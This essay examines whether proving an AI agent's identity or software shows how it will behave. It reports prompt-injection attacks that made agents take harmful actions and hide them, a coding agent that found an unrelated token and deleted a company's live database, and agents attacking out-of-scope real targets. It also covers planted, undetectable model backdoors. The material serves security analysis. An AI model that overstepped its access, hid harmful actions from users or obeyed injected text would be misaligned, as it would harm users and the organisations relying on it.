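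*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. The organisers, led by the security company Gray Swan, wrote 41 scenarios. The agent called tools in 18 of them, for example in shopping or finance, worked on code in 15, and operated a computer through the screen in 8.

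In each scenario, the agent had an ordinary task, and the attacker wrote one piece of the outside material the agent would read, such as an email or a web page. In one, a user asked which emails were urgent, and the attacker used a marketing email to try to make the agent mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and then hid it from the user in its final answer.

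Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that called tools were the most vulnerable, at 4.8%, compared with 3.1% for agents operating a screen and 2.5% for agents working on code.

For a bank or supplier, these figures are too low in one respect, because they leave out harmful actions that the agent disclosed. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those. A misdirected payment has still left the account if the agent discloses it, although the user can react sooner.

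The figures are probably too high in another respect. Attackers could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, and real attackers rarely have either advantage. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is in a single turn. Several of these researchers work for companies whose models the competition ranked, though participants did not know which model they were attacking. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan first held the competition in late 2025 and repeated it up to August 2026, so the ranking may have changed.

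A low success rate per attempt gives limited protection against an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success, the attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once after 139 attempts, or after eight if the rate is 8.5%. Independence is a crude assumption, but successes in the competition did rise roughly in proportion to attempts.

The supplier cares about the share of orders that come from a hijacked agent. Suppose the purchasing agent meets one hostile text for every 100 orders. An attack success rate of 0.5% would then spoil one order in 20,000, and a rate of 8.5% about one in 1,200. Both are within the limit of one bad order in a thousand for laptops that cost 9,990 dollars and sell for 10,000, but at the higher rate the agent could make almost no mistakes of its own without exceeding that limit.

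Hijacking an agent can also let an attacker use accounts that a person has already logged in to. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers combined conventional software flaws with an agent hijack, and the attack succeeded about half the time. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have impersonated the user on other websites where the user was logged in, sending requests from a genuine session.

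### A deletion nobody asked for

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation software for car-rental firms. No attacker was involved. The founder, Crane, gives a first-hand account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy for testing. When it ran into a mismatched credential, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It looked for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and sent the command. Nine seconds later the database was gone, along with the backups stored on the same volume.

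Railway's account agrees with Crane's on the main facts. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the request was authenticated, that Railway's interface treated it like one from any deployment script, and that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. The two sides disagree about whether the token's permissions could have been limited. Crane, who had created the token to manage web domains, says every Railway token carried full permissions. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but admits that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious.

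Crane first restored a three-month-old backup and spent a day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records and emails. Railway later recovered the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that the disruption lasted 30 hours. Railway now holds all deletions for 48 hours so that customers can reverse them, which would limit the damage no matter who sent the command.

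The deletion looks like a misjudgement. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the command would affect only the staging copy. That reply is weak evidence about the cause, since the model wrote it afterwards and on request. The sequence of actions is better evidence, and both companies describe it in much the same way.

The PocketOS case is an imperfect example of an agent with valid credentials, because the token was valid but Crane had never given it to the agent. Railway could not detect this, since the token worked for whoever held it.

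### Goals the principal did not set

In one test, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found agents pursuing targets of their own. It ran a cyber-security challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Of the 19 such actions AISI counted, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its safeguards against misuse, took two. In a separate simulation that AISI reported in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber safeguards switched off, attacked out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs, though it may have noticed that the environment was simulated (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026).

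AISI wanted its agents to solve the challenge and had not asked them to attack outsiders. An agent that adopts such an attack as a step towards its assignment has taken on a goal its principal did not set, even if the final goal is still the principal's. This is hard to separate from misjudgement, since nobody at PocketOS had asked for a deletion either, but the two need different remedies. Better information about Railway's volumes might have stopped the PocketOS agent, if the agent's explanation was accurate. Better information would not be enough for an agent that already knows its target is out of scope.

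With a certificate that named the agent and its operator, the people affected would have known whom to contact, but the certificate would not have stopped the agent from acting.

### Changes after the credential is issued

An agent's credential can stay valid after the operator rewrites the agent's instructions or the provider replaces the model behind the same name. Otsuka and colleagues contrast this with checks on people, which rely on features such as fingerprints that stay the same between enrolment and use. An agent has no comparable feature that fixes its behaviour.

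Short-lived credentials help only if the issuer rechecks the parts of the agent that could have changed. Kalyanasundaram, in *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents*, mentions that the first openly malicious package for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, leaked data for two weeks before anyone detected it. An agent with an hourly certificate would have renewed it more than 300 times in that time. Every renewal could have succeeded if the issuer checked only the agent's account and software image, and not the tools it had connected to.

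There is less public evidence of harm from operators altering their own agents than from prompt injection. An operator has little reason to announce such a change, and outsiders may see only that the agent has started to behave differently.

### Stolen access

The theft of Salesloft Drift tokens in 2025 was a straightforward identity failure. Drift is a chat product from Salesloft, a sales-software company, and customers had connected it to their Salesforce accounts. Thieves stole the OAuth tokens for those connections and used them to copy customers' data. Salesforce accepted the thieves' requests as if Drift had sent them, so the thieves did not need to mislead Drift's software. The stolen tokens would have been useless if each had worked only with a private key that the thieves did not have.

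The breach that Spain's data protection agency publicised in September 2026 is harder to classify. According to The Straits Times' *Spanish data watchdog publicises first AI agent-linked data breach report*, the affected organisation told the agency that an AI agent had logged in and searched the application for weaknesses. It then altered personal data and viewed billing records. Biometric Update's *Agents are going rogue, and it's up to the identity sector* says the agent "went rogue". Infobae's *Protección de Datos notifica el primer ataque ejecutado por un agente* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that a third party appears to have used the agent as an instrument. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack* also concludes that an attacker was using it.

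According to that account, the agent did what its operator wanted, and the organisation that admitted it was the victim. Published reports do not explain how the agent obtained a working login. If the attacker stole someone's password, a stronger credential might have kept the agent out. If the attacker opened an account in the usual way, the login was genuine but the attacker's intentions were bad. The agency is still reviewing the notification and warns that a single case does not establish a trend.

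### Are these really identity failures?

Some security researchers think that talk of rogue agents hides a familiar engineering fault. Kalyanasundaram discusses a May 2025 demonstration in which researchers planted text in a GitHub issue (a public report of a software problem). The text hijacked an AI assistant that read it and made the assistant leak private code. Kalyanasundaram blames the lack of "an identity and permission boundary" around the agent, and argues that narrow, single-purpose tokens would have limited the damage even after the hijacking. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) predicts that agents will multiply confused deputies "at superhuman rates" and recommends Hardy's remedy, capabilities.

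This view is most convincing when one agent impersonates another. If a stranger's agent poses as the supplier's agent, the purchasing agent needs proof that the other side holds the supplier's key. Alignment, the work of making an AI system's goals match those of the people it serves, cannot provide that proof.

The claim covers two different remedies, however, and they perform very differently on the cases.

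| Case | Would stronger proof of identity have prevented it? | Would narrower permission have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | Probably, if the tokens had required a key the thieves lacked | No, but the thieves might have copied less |
| Spanish breach, 2026 | Unknown, because the source of the login is unknown | Unknown, because the agent also exploited a flaw in the application |
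| PocketOS, 2026 | Only if the token had required a key the agent could not reach | Yes, unless the agent had found a more powerful token |
| GitHub demonstration, 2025 | No | Largely |
| ChatGPT Agent test, 2025 | No | Partly, if the user had been logged in to fewer sites |
| Deadline email in the competition | No | No, because the task needs the same permission |
| AISI's live incident and GPT-6 Astra simulation, 2026 | No | Not by narrowing a token, though cutting off the targets would have |

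Only the Drift theft is clearly a failure to establish who was calling. Narrower permissions would have helped much more than better identity checks. They would have prevented the PocketOS deletion while taking away very little that the agent needed, because managing web domains never requires permission to delete a database. In the supplier's calculation, narrowing a permission mostly reduces L, the loss from a bad action. It reduces the chance of a bad action only when it makes that action impossible.

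The deadline email is a case where this doesn't work. Dziemian and colleagues chose harmful actions that were close to the agent's task. An agent that sorts email must be able to mark messages as read, and the attack gets it to do that to the wrong message. Issuing a separate capability for each message would require someone to choose the messages, which is the agent's job. A permission that specifies an order down to the address has the same problem.

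Defenders of the identity view could reply that the fault still lies in the system's design rather than in the model's goals. There is good evidence for this. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, which suggests that the models share a weakness. Dziemian and colleagues therefore recommend designs that keep untrusted text away from decisions about what the agent does next. A hijacked agent also need not have bad goals of its own, since it may be faithfully following instructions from the wrong person.

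That reply does not fit AISI's incident, where nobody has suggested that an outsider was giving the orders. The incident could still be called a permission problem, because cutting off internet access would have prevented the attacks. But in that broad sense every harm is a permission problem, since forbidding an action always prevents it. Forbidding the action also stops the agent from doing any useful work that depends on it.

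The supplier can do little about any of this, because the buyer decides how narrow its agent's permissions are and how the agent handles text from strangers. The supplier can see the scope of those permissions in the token, but can't tell from it whether the agent had just opened a hostile invoice.

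## Does proving which software is running show how it will act?

Suppose the supplier could find out everything the buyer has installed: the exact weights of the model, the agent's standing instructions and the code of every tool it can call. Ordinary credentials reveal much less. SPIRE's process checks can cover the package a program started from, and OIDC-A has a claim for evidence about software, but neither necessarily covers the model or its prompt. If identity can ever be enough for trust, it should be enough when the supplier knows all of this.

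Remote attestation is the usual way to prove which software a machine is running. The machine generates a report identifying the software and signs it with a key that the software cannot access.

### How remote attestation works

*RFC 9334*, an IETF document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes the general procedure. In the laptop order, it begins when the buyer's machine starts. Code built into the hardware computes a hash of the next program to run, that program does the same for the one after it, and the chain continues up to the operating system. The buyer can extend the chain to the agent's code, its model file and its prompt. A security chip then signs the list of hashes with a private key that never leaves the chip.

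The list goes to a verifier, which might be a company that both sides trust. The verifier checks the signature using a statement from the chip's maker vouching for the chip. It then compares each hash with its reference values, the hashes of software it already considers acceptable, and signs a result. The agent can show that result to several suppliers. Alternatively, a supplier can receive the raw list and forward it to the verifier. Either way, the supplier applies its own policy to the result to decide whether to accept the order.

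The verifier can stop the agent from reusing an old report by sending an unpredictable number that the chip must sign along with the hashes. This proves that the signature is recent, but the machine may have taken the measurements earlier, when it started. Birkholz and colleagues also acknowledge that a machine's state can change immediately after any report.

No step in this procedure checks how the software behaves. The verifier confirms that a hash is on its list, and somebody had reasons for putting it there. Birkholz and colleagues carefully distinguish trust, which they define as a choice, from trustworthiness, a quality that can inform the choice. They write of systems verified to be in a good state "for some value of 'good'".

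### What secure hardware can measure, and at what cost

Most current designs run the software in a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine whose memory the processor encrypts and isolates from everything else, including the machine's owner. Early versions protected a single process and had little memory. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) explains that newer ones protect a whole virtual machine, which leaves room for a language model. Such an environment can hash any file it loads, including weights, prompts and tool code.

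Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The enclaves required them to run the model on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics processor (GPU), and they compressed the weights to save memory. The prototype produced 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) a second, at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. On a GPU without this protection, the uncompressed model produced 202 tokens a second at $0.12, so the protected version cost about 48 times as much. The enclave itself only slightly more than doubled the cost of running on an ordinary processor, so most of the difference came from the lack of a GPU. They expect an overhead of about five times with GPUs that support protected computing. In mid-2025 that protection could not cover several GPUs at once, which ruled out the largest models.

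This arrangement would not cover many purchasing agents, because they call a model on another company's servers, and that company would also have to attest. Everyone must also trust the hardware's maker. Researchers have found several attacks on these environments, including side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing. The evidence is even weaker without secure hardware. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* relies on reports from the computer that hosts the agent, and an intruder who controls that computer can falsify them.

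### The same argument in 2004

Security researchers disagreed about ordinary programs in much the same way more than twenty years ago. An alliance of large computer companies was promoting chips that would let a remote party, such as a film distributor, check the software on a customer's machine. In *Semantic Remote Attestation*, Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004) objected that cryptography "is good at certifying entities" but not at certifying behaviour. They argued that the remote party wants to know what a program does but learns only which program it is, and so has to rely on the vendor's word for how it behaves.

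Hashes were also awkward in practice because a customer could install any subset of the available patches. Ten independent patches give 1,024 possible versions of one program, and the verifier needs a reference value for each.

Haldar and colleagues proposed a trusted virtual machine that runs other programs and controls everything they do, as the Java runtime does. Instead of requesting a program's hash, a remote party has the virtual machine check a property of the program, such as whether it reaches the network only through a restricted interface. The virtual machine could also enforce a rule while the program runs. The remote party still identifies the virtual machine by its hash, so the proposal uses identity for one small, trusted component and behaviour for the programs it runs.

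In *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, Sadeghi and Stüble also worried about competition. A distributor that must examine every configuration before accepting it will examine only the most common ones, which could shut out Linux and other alternatives. They wanted machines to attest properties, such as strict separation between processes, without disclosing the configuration. Bechtold noted in *Property-based Remote Attestation* (2005) that their scheme, unlike that of Haldar and colleagues, translates between properties and concrete configurations. A trusted third party would do this by evaluating a configuration and certifying that it has the property.

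An evaluator must then determine which properties a configuration has. Sadeghi and Stüble conceded that this is "difficult, if not impossible" in practice, and left the method of evaluation open.

Showing how software will act is harder when it includes a language model. Haldar and colleagues' virtual machine could check a program's properties because Java code declares its structure. A model's weights are billions of numbers, and none is labeled with its effect on an order. The old methods still suit the agent's tools and the program around the model, but evaluators mostly have to run the model itself and watch what it does. Recent proposals face the same difficulty. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) would include an agent's "behavioral scope" in its identity, and a supplier would need to ask how anyone had established that scope.

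### A hash tells the supplier which test results apply

Attestation lets the supplier check that the agent placing an order is the one the laboratory tested. Without it, the supplier knows only that the laboratory once tested something the buyer called its purchasing agent.

This can change the supplier's decision. Suppose the laboratory ran 5,000 simulated orders and found 25 bad ones, or one in 200. To save money, the buyer then sends a tenth of its orders through a cheaper model that gets one order in ten wrong. The chance of a good order is now

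$$0.9 \times 0.995 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.9855$$

A supplier that can recover enough of its losses to set its threshold at 0.99 should refuse these orders. If attestation rules out the cheaper model, the probability of a good order returns to 0.995 and the supplier should accept. Attestation cannot raise it further, because the remaining bad orders come from the agent that the laboratory tested.

The experiments in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* show the same pattern. The researchers secretly replaced an agent's model with GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older one. Without any checks, the swap succeeded in every trial because the replacement did the job. Once the system compared the agent's model, tools and prompt with approved versions, it stopped every swap. It also stopped every attempt to edit the agent's instructions, up from 27%. The checks had no effect on prompt injection, and about half of those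 attacks failed with or without them. But results varied widely by model, with one resisting the injection in 93% of trials and two never resisting it. A supplier that knew which model was calling would therefore have known a good deal about its vulnerability, provided somebody had already tested that model. The study was a simulation with five mostly small, older models, so its percentages are a poor guide to current agents.

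### Attestable audits and AgentDID

Schnabl and colleagues designed their system to link test results to a particular model when the model's owner and the auditor do not trust each other. The owner doesn't want to hand over the weights, and the auditor doesn't want the owner to see the test questions and train the model on them. Each checks the attestation of a trusted execution environment, then encrypts its material and sends it there. The environment runs the tests and publishes the result with a signature that covers the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. When a customer later uses the model in another such environment, that environment loads only weights whose hash matches the published one. Each answer comes with signed evidence that links it to the prompt, the model and the audit result.

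The design weakens this connection by letting an owner whose model is too large for the audit environment compress it there, have the compressed version audited, and deploy the original, on the argument that one approximates the other. In the prototype, the compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the uncompressed one 58.9%, though the two also had different context sizes. A supplier that relied on the audit would be applying one model's results to another, which the hash should prevent.

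In *AgentDID*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) put test results in a credential. An issuer checks who created the agent, tries out its tools and runs it through a standard benchmark. It then signs a statement that includes the benchmark's name and version, the score and a link to the full report. Their example credential records a score of 0.785 out of 1 on AgentBench, including 0.75 for using tools in a web shop.

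The issuer sends the agent a fresh prompt and checks the reply for a watermark, a statistical pattern that the model's developer has built into its output and that anyone can detect. This suits agents whose models run on someone else's servers, but it proves less than hashing the model would. An agent could forward that one prompt to the claimed model and do its work with a different model. The credential is also tied to the agent's identifier, so the operator can rewrite the agent's prompt the next day and keep the score until the credential expires.

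Xu and colleagues therefore add checks at the time of contact. The relying party can ask the agent to summarise a text, look up the date and compute a hash before a deadline. It can also compare hashes of the conversation to confirm that neither side has lost part of it. These checks show that the agent is responding, has its tools and has the full conversation, but a dishonest agent would pass them as easily as an honest one.

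### Known software can still surprise its maker

A matching hash shows that the running software is the same software that was tested, so the test results apply to it. But those results describe only how it handled the test inputs. A purchasing agent that placed 4,975 good orders in a laboratory may later receive an invoice unlike any in its tests. However many tests were run, a matching hash doesn't show how the software will handle inputs nobody tried.

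The same software can act differently even when given the same input. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the program around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Schnabl and colleagues ran the same compressed model on three set-ups, and it scored 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6% on the MMLU benchmark. They attribute the differences to this random choice. An operator can make the program always choose the most likely token, which removes most of the variation, but that token may still be a bad choice.

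Proving which model is running shows little about how it will act. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, says that OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had the model's weights and training records, and attestation could have given an outsider at most a small part of that knowledge, but OpenAI still based its decision on how the model behaved in tests. If OpenAI had released the model anyway, every copy would have passed attestation despite the problem those tests found.

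OpenAI's decision shows that a leading developer could not yet do without behavioural tests of its own model. Few details of the tests are public, however, and one company's decision cannot show that studying weights will never reveal how a model will act. Identity still mattered, because the results counted against GPT-6.1 Astra only if OpenAI had tested that model.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

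In 1953 Henry Rice proved that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. People in this debate sometimes cite his result as proof that nobody can predict software from its code.

No checker can always determine whether a program will ever send an order to an unlisted address. Such a checker could also determine whether any given program eventually finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that. To test a program P, one would remove P's own ability to place orders, then add a final line that sends an order to an unlisted address once P has finished. The new program would send that order exactly when P finishes, so checking it would show whether P finishes.

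Rice's theorem rules out only a single method that answers correctly for every program. People can still prove things about a particular program, or use a checker that sometimes returns no answer. They can also enforce a property without predicting what the agent will do. For example, a buyer can run the agent inside another program that blocks every order to an unlisted address.

Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to a language model on its own. Each step of a model takes a fixed amount of arithmetic, and the model can read only a limited amount of text, so in principle somebody could test every input. There are too many to test in practice, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 inputs of just 100 tokens, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Cleverer methods than exhaustive search might still establish particular properties of the model. An agent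 that can write programs and store unlimited notes comes closer to the general case the theorem covers.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give a stronger reason to doubt how much inspection can reveal. They consider a customer, such as a bank, that pays someone else to train a classifier to approve or reject loans. A dishonest trainer wants to be able to reverse the classifier's decision on any application by making a slight change to the application.

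A trainer can use digital signatures to hide a backdoor in a classifier that decides on applications. The trainer adds a hidden check for whether part of an application encodes a valid signature on the rest, made with the trainer's private key. If it does, the classifier gives the trainer's preferred answer. Someone who can only submit applications and read the decisions would have to forge a signature to find even one case where the altered classifier differs from the original. Someone who examines the network might notice the check.

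Their other construction withstands such an examination. The trainer follows the prescribed training method but draws some of the random numbers it uses from a distribution with a secret structure. Even with every weight and all the training data, the customer has no feasible way to tell the resulting model from an honestly trained one. Proof that the trainer ran the right algorithm would help only if it also covered how the trainer chose the random numbers.

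Both results assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in a reasonable time. The signature construction assumes that nobody can forge signatures, which the supplier already relies on. The other construction applies to classifiers built on a technique called random Fourier features, and it depends on the hardness of a problem related to lattices, the regular grids of points behind several modern encryption schemes. A variant for simple networks with one hidden layer relies on a different assumption. Goldwasser and colleagues did not prove the same for the large transformer networks that language-model agents use, and their work is not evidence that any deployed model contains such a backdoor.

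The result means that the supplier cannot rule out a secret trigger by checking that the weights match a hash, even if an independent laboratory has inspected and tested those weights. The supplier would have to rely on the party that trained them, and the hash gives no information about that party.

### When knowing the code is enough

A program's hash can show how it will act if someone has proved how that program behaves. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system core, produced a machine-checked proof that its code does what its specification requires. As long as the hardware works and the proof's other assumptions hold, a relying party that confirms through attestation that this code is running knows how it will respond to every input the specification covers, and tests would add little. Sadeghi and Stüble hoped that proof-carrying code, in which a program arrives with a proof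 that the recipient can check automatically, might eventually give the same assurance about some properties of whole platforms.

Knowing the code can even make cooperation possible between strangers who have every reason to cheat. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it moves. The laptop order can serve as an example. Suppose the laptops cost the supplier 8,000 dollars and are worth 12,000 to the buyer, at a price of 10,000. The two sides act at the same moment, will never deal again and cannot go to court. The gains and losses in dollars are:

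| | Supplier ships | Supplier keeps the laptops |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays | Buyer +2,000, supplier +2,000 | Buyer −10,000, supplier +10,000 |
| Buyer does not pay | Buyer +12,000, supplier −8,000 | Both 0 |

The buyer and supplier face what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. The buyer does better by not paying, whether the supplier ships the laptops (12,000 against 2,000) or keeps them (0 against a loss of 10,000). The supplier's reasoning is similar, so both cheat and end with nothing, although an honest exchange would have earned each of them 2,000.

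Now let each side submit a program instead of acting directly. Both submit this text:

```
if the other program's text is identical to mine:
    do my part of the exchange
else:
    do nothing
```

The texts match, so the buyer's program pays and the supplier's program ships. If the buyer instead submitted a program that never pays, the supplier's program would detect the difference and keep the laptops, leaving the buyer with 0 instead of 2,000. Any other substitute would also fail the comparison, so the buyer could do no better than 0. The same is true for the supplier. The pair is therefore an equilibrium, since neither side can gain by changing its program alone.

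Two programs that always cheat are also an equilibrium, so the method permits cooperation without guaranteeing it. It is fragile too, because a single extra space in either program's text would end the deal. But this is where attestation is most useful, since each side must be sure that the program it read is the one that will make the move, and a signed measurement can provide that assurance.

### Why language-model agents seldom qualify

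Suppose both companies now use language-model agents with identical weights and the instruction "keep the bargain if the other agent is identical to you". The hashes match, but the outcome is still uncertain. In Tennenholtz's program, the comparison determines the move, whereas a language model's output depends on the instruction and everything else in its context, such as an invoice the buyer's agent has just read. The two agents may also sample different answers. In practice, nearly all companies use different prompts, so their agents would fail the comparison anyway.

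A proof in the style of seL4 would first need a precise statement of good conduct. Sadeghi and Stüble observed that not even film and music distributors could formally specify the properties they wanted from a customer's machine. A procurement manager would find it harder still to specify an agent's good conduct, because the manager cannot foresee every order worth placing. Even if the manager succeeded, nobody has a practical way to prove that a large language model satisfies such a specification.

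The program around the model is a better candidate for attestation, because it can be short, ordinary code that refuses any order above 15,000 dollars or to an unlisted address, whatever the model proposes. The buyer could attest that program to the supplier, giving the supplier evidence about limits it otherwise has to take on trust. Haldar and colleagues' virtual machine worked on the same principle.

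Such rules cover only the actions their authors anticipated. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* tested a rule against an agent changing another organisation's records, and the share of attempts that failed rose from 16% to 71%. A rule against processing the same transaction twice raised the corresponding share from 15% to 75%. The second rule relied on a transaction number in what the agent wrote to the database, and some models left the number out.

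## How much evidence of behaviour is enough?

A supplier that cannot predict an agent's conduct from its software has to rely on what others have seen the agent do. A thousand orders completed without problems may be plenty of evidence for one decision and far too little for another, and their value as evidence also depends on who kept the record.

### Who sees what an agent does

| Evidence | Who observes the agent | What the observer can miss | Who could falsify it |
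|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | The developer, the operator or a laboratory | Situations that nobody put in the tests | The operator, by submitting a different agent, or the tester |
| Signed action logs | The operator's systems, or the services the agent calls | Actions outside the logged tools, and whether anyone wanted the logged ones | Whoever holds the signing key |
| Live monitoring | The operator or a contractor | Harm that appears later or in someone else's systems | The operator, by routing some work around the monitor |
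| Ratings by counterparties | Suppliers and others who dealt with the agent | Harm to the agent's own principal | The raters, by lying or colluding |
| Incident reports | Victims, operators, journalists and regulators | Harm that nobody noticed or admitted | Whoever files the report, or an operator that stays silent |

Observers can disagree about what counts as a failure. The supplier sees whether payment arrives but not whether the manager wanted the laptops, so it may give the top rating to an order that the manager considers a mistake.

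A signature protects a log only from the moment of signing. An operator that writes the log and holds the key can leave out a bad order before signing. The problem grows when agents hire other agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a conceptual paper from Google DeepMind, suggests that an agent sign a report on the work of any agent it hires and pass the report up the chain. The recipient must then trust the signer's ability to monitor, which a third party could certify.

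Incident reports record failures but not successes. The PocketOS deletion shows that a coding agent can destroy a live database, but not whether this happens once in a thousand tasks or once in ten million, because nobody counted the tasks that ended well.

Ratings depend heavily on what the raters judge. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a service that collects ratings from agents that have used a tool or dealt with another agent. The researchers had a language model rate comments by 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social platform for agents. An agent's average rating had almost no correlation with its karma, the platform's own score, which the researchers regard as a measure of popularity. The model's ratings may be the better guide to trustworthiness, but the researchers checked them only against a second model's ratings,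 which isn't enough to establish that.

A bad record can also be hard to find. Chard and colleagues searched Cairn for tools and data sources by describing a task. The right one appeared in the first five results 34% of the time if its reviews were mostly negative, and 72% of the time otherwise. A supplier that searches for warnings and finds none may therefore have missed them.

### From a clean record to a probability

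We assume for now that future orders resemble past ones, so every order has the same unknown probability p of going well. ElSalamouny (2009) points out that this probability is also fixed over time in the standard model.

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed that model for online markets. It starts by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Each good outcome then shifts weight towards high values of p, and each bad outcome shifts weight towards low ones. After r good and s bad outcomes, the weights form a curve called a Beta distribution, whose average is

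$$\frac{r+1}{r+s+2}$$

This is the same as adding one imaginary good order and one imaginary bad one to the record. An agent with no record gets 0.5, and an agent with seven good orders and one bad gets 0.8. After 998 good orders and no bad ones, the expected rate is 999/1,000, or 0.999. That equals the acceptance threshold for laptops that cost 9,990 dollars and sell for 10,000, so one more good order would make the sale worthwhile.

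Doctors often use a different calculation when they have seen no failures. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons that an operation with no complications so far may still be risky. By the rule of three, if no complication has occurred in n patients, the 95% upper limit on the complication rate is about 3/n.

To derive it, let f be the agent's true failure rate. The probability of n clean orders in a row is (1 − f) multiplied by itself n times. The rule finds the failure rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

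$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\text{so}\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-f)} \approx \frac{3}{f}$$

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − f) is close to −f when f is small. For a failure rate of one in a thousand, n is about 3,000.

### Why 998 orders and 3,000 orders can both be right

The Beta figure is an average over the failure rates the agent might have, whereas the rule of three gives a rate the agent probably does not exceed. After 998 clean orders, the average is one failure in a thousand, but the same Beta curve leaves a 37% chance that the true rate is higher. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 2,994 clean orders, almost the same number as the rule of three requires. The gap therefore comes almost entirely from requiring 95% confidence rather than from the choice of model.

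The average is the right number for a supplier that is indifferent to risk, because the expected profit on an order depends only on it. A small firm has more reason to use the upper limit. After 998 clean orders, the limit is about one failure in 333. If that were the true rate, a firm that relied on the record to accept thousands of orders would lose three times as much to bad orders as it expected.

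Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that upper limits can backfire when people use them in further calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes a similar criticism, that the pessimism compounds when people combine probabilities. Suppose an order passes through five agents, each with 3,000 clean runs. Adding their upper limits of 0.1% gives 0.5%. But if every failure rate was equally likely at the start, the chance that the five true rates add up to more than 0.5% is below 0.1%, not 5%. A supplier that used the 0.5% figure could turn away a lot of profitable business.

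The number of clean orders needed also depends on the starting assumption. Treating all values of p as equally likely is one of several neutral-sounding choices. Under another, the Jeffreys prior, 499 clean orders are enough for an expected rate of 0.999. Winkler and colleagues recommend using whatever information is available instead. If the supplier knows that similar agents place one bad order in 200, it could start as though it had seen 199 good orders and one bad, and would then need 800 clean orders. This is sensible as long as the agents are similar.

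A single bad order in the record considerably raises the number of orders needed. The supplier then needs 1,998 orders in total for an expected success rate of 0.999, and about 4,700 for 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand.

### Rarer and worse failures

The required record grows in proportion to the rarity of the failure. The last column assumes that an agent places 100 orders a day.

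| Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean orders needed for the expected rate | Clean orders needed for 95% confidence | Time needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 98 | About 300 | 3 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 998 | About 3,000 | 30 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99,998 | About 300,000 | 8 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 999,998 | About 3,000,000 | 82 years |

The lower rows matter when a single failure is very expensive. If a good order earns the supplier 10 dollars and a bad one could cost it a million, the supplier should accept at most one bad order in 100,000. Few agents will run unchanged for the eight years needed to show that. An operator with a thousand copies could collect the evidence in three days, but only if the copies are identical and do not all face the same few situations. Three thousand orders for the same laptop from the same supplier provide much less information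 than the formula assumes.

Testers can save time by concentrating on the dangerous cases. Suppose a hijacking is the only failure that could cost a million dollars, and the agent meets one hostile text in every 100 orders. If the agent resists all of 3,000 hostile texts in a laboratory, the hijacking rate is probably below one in 1,000 hostile texts, or one in 100,000 orders. Without such tests, it would take 300,000 ordinary orders without a hijacking to reach the same conclusion. The method's weakness is that it assumes real attackers will write texts like the laboratory's.

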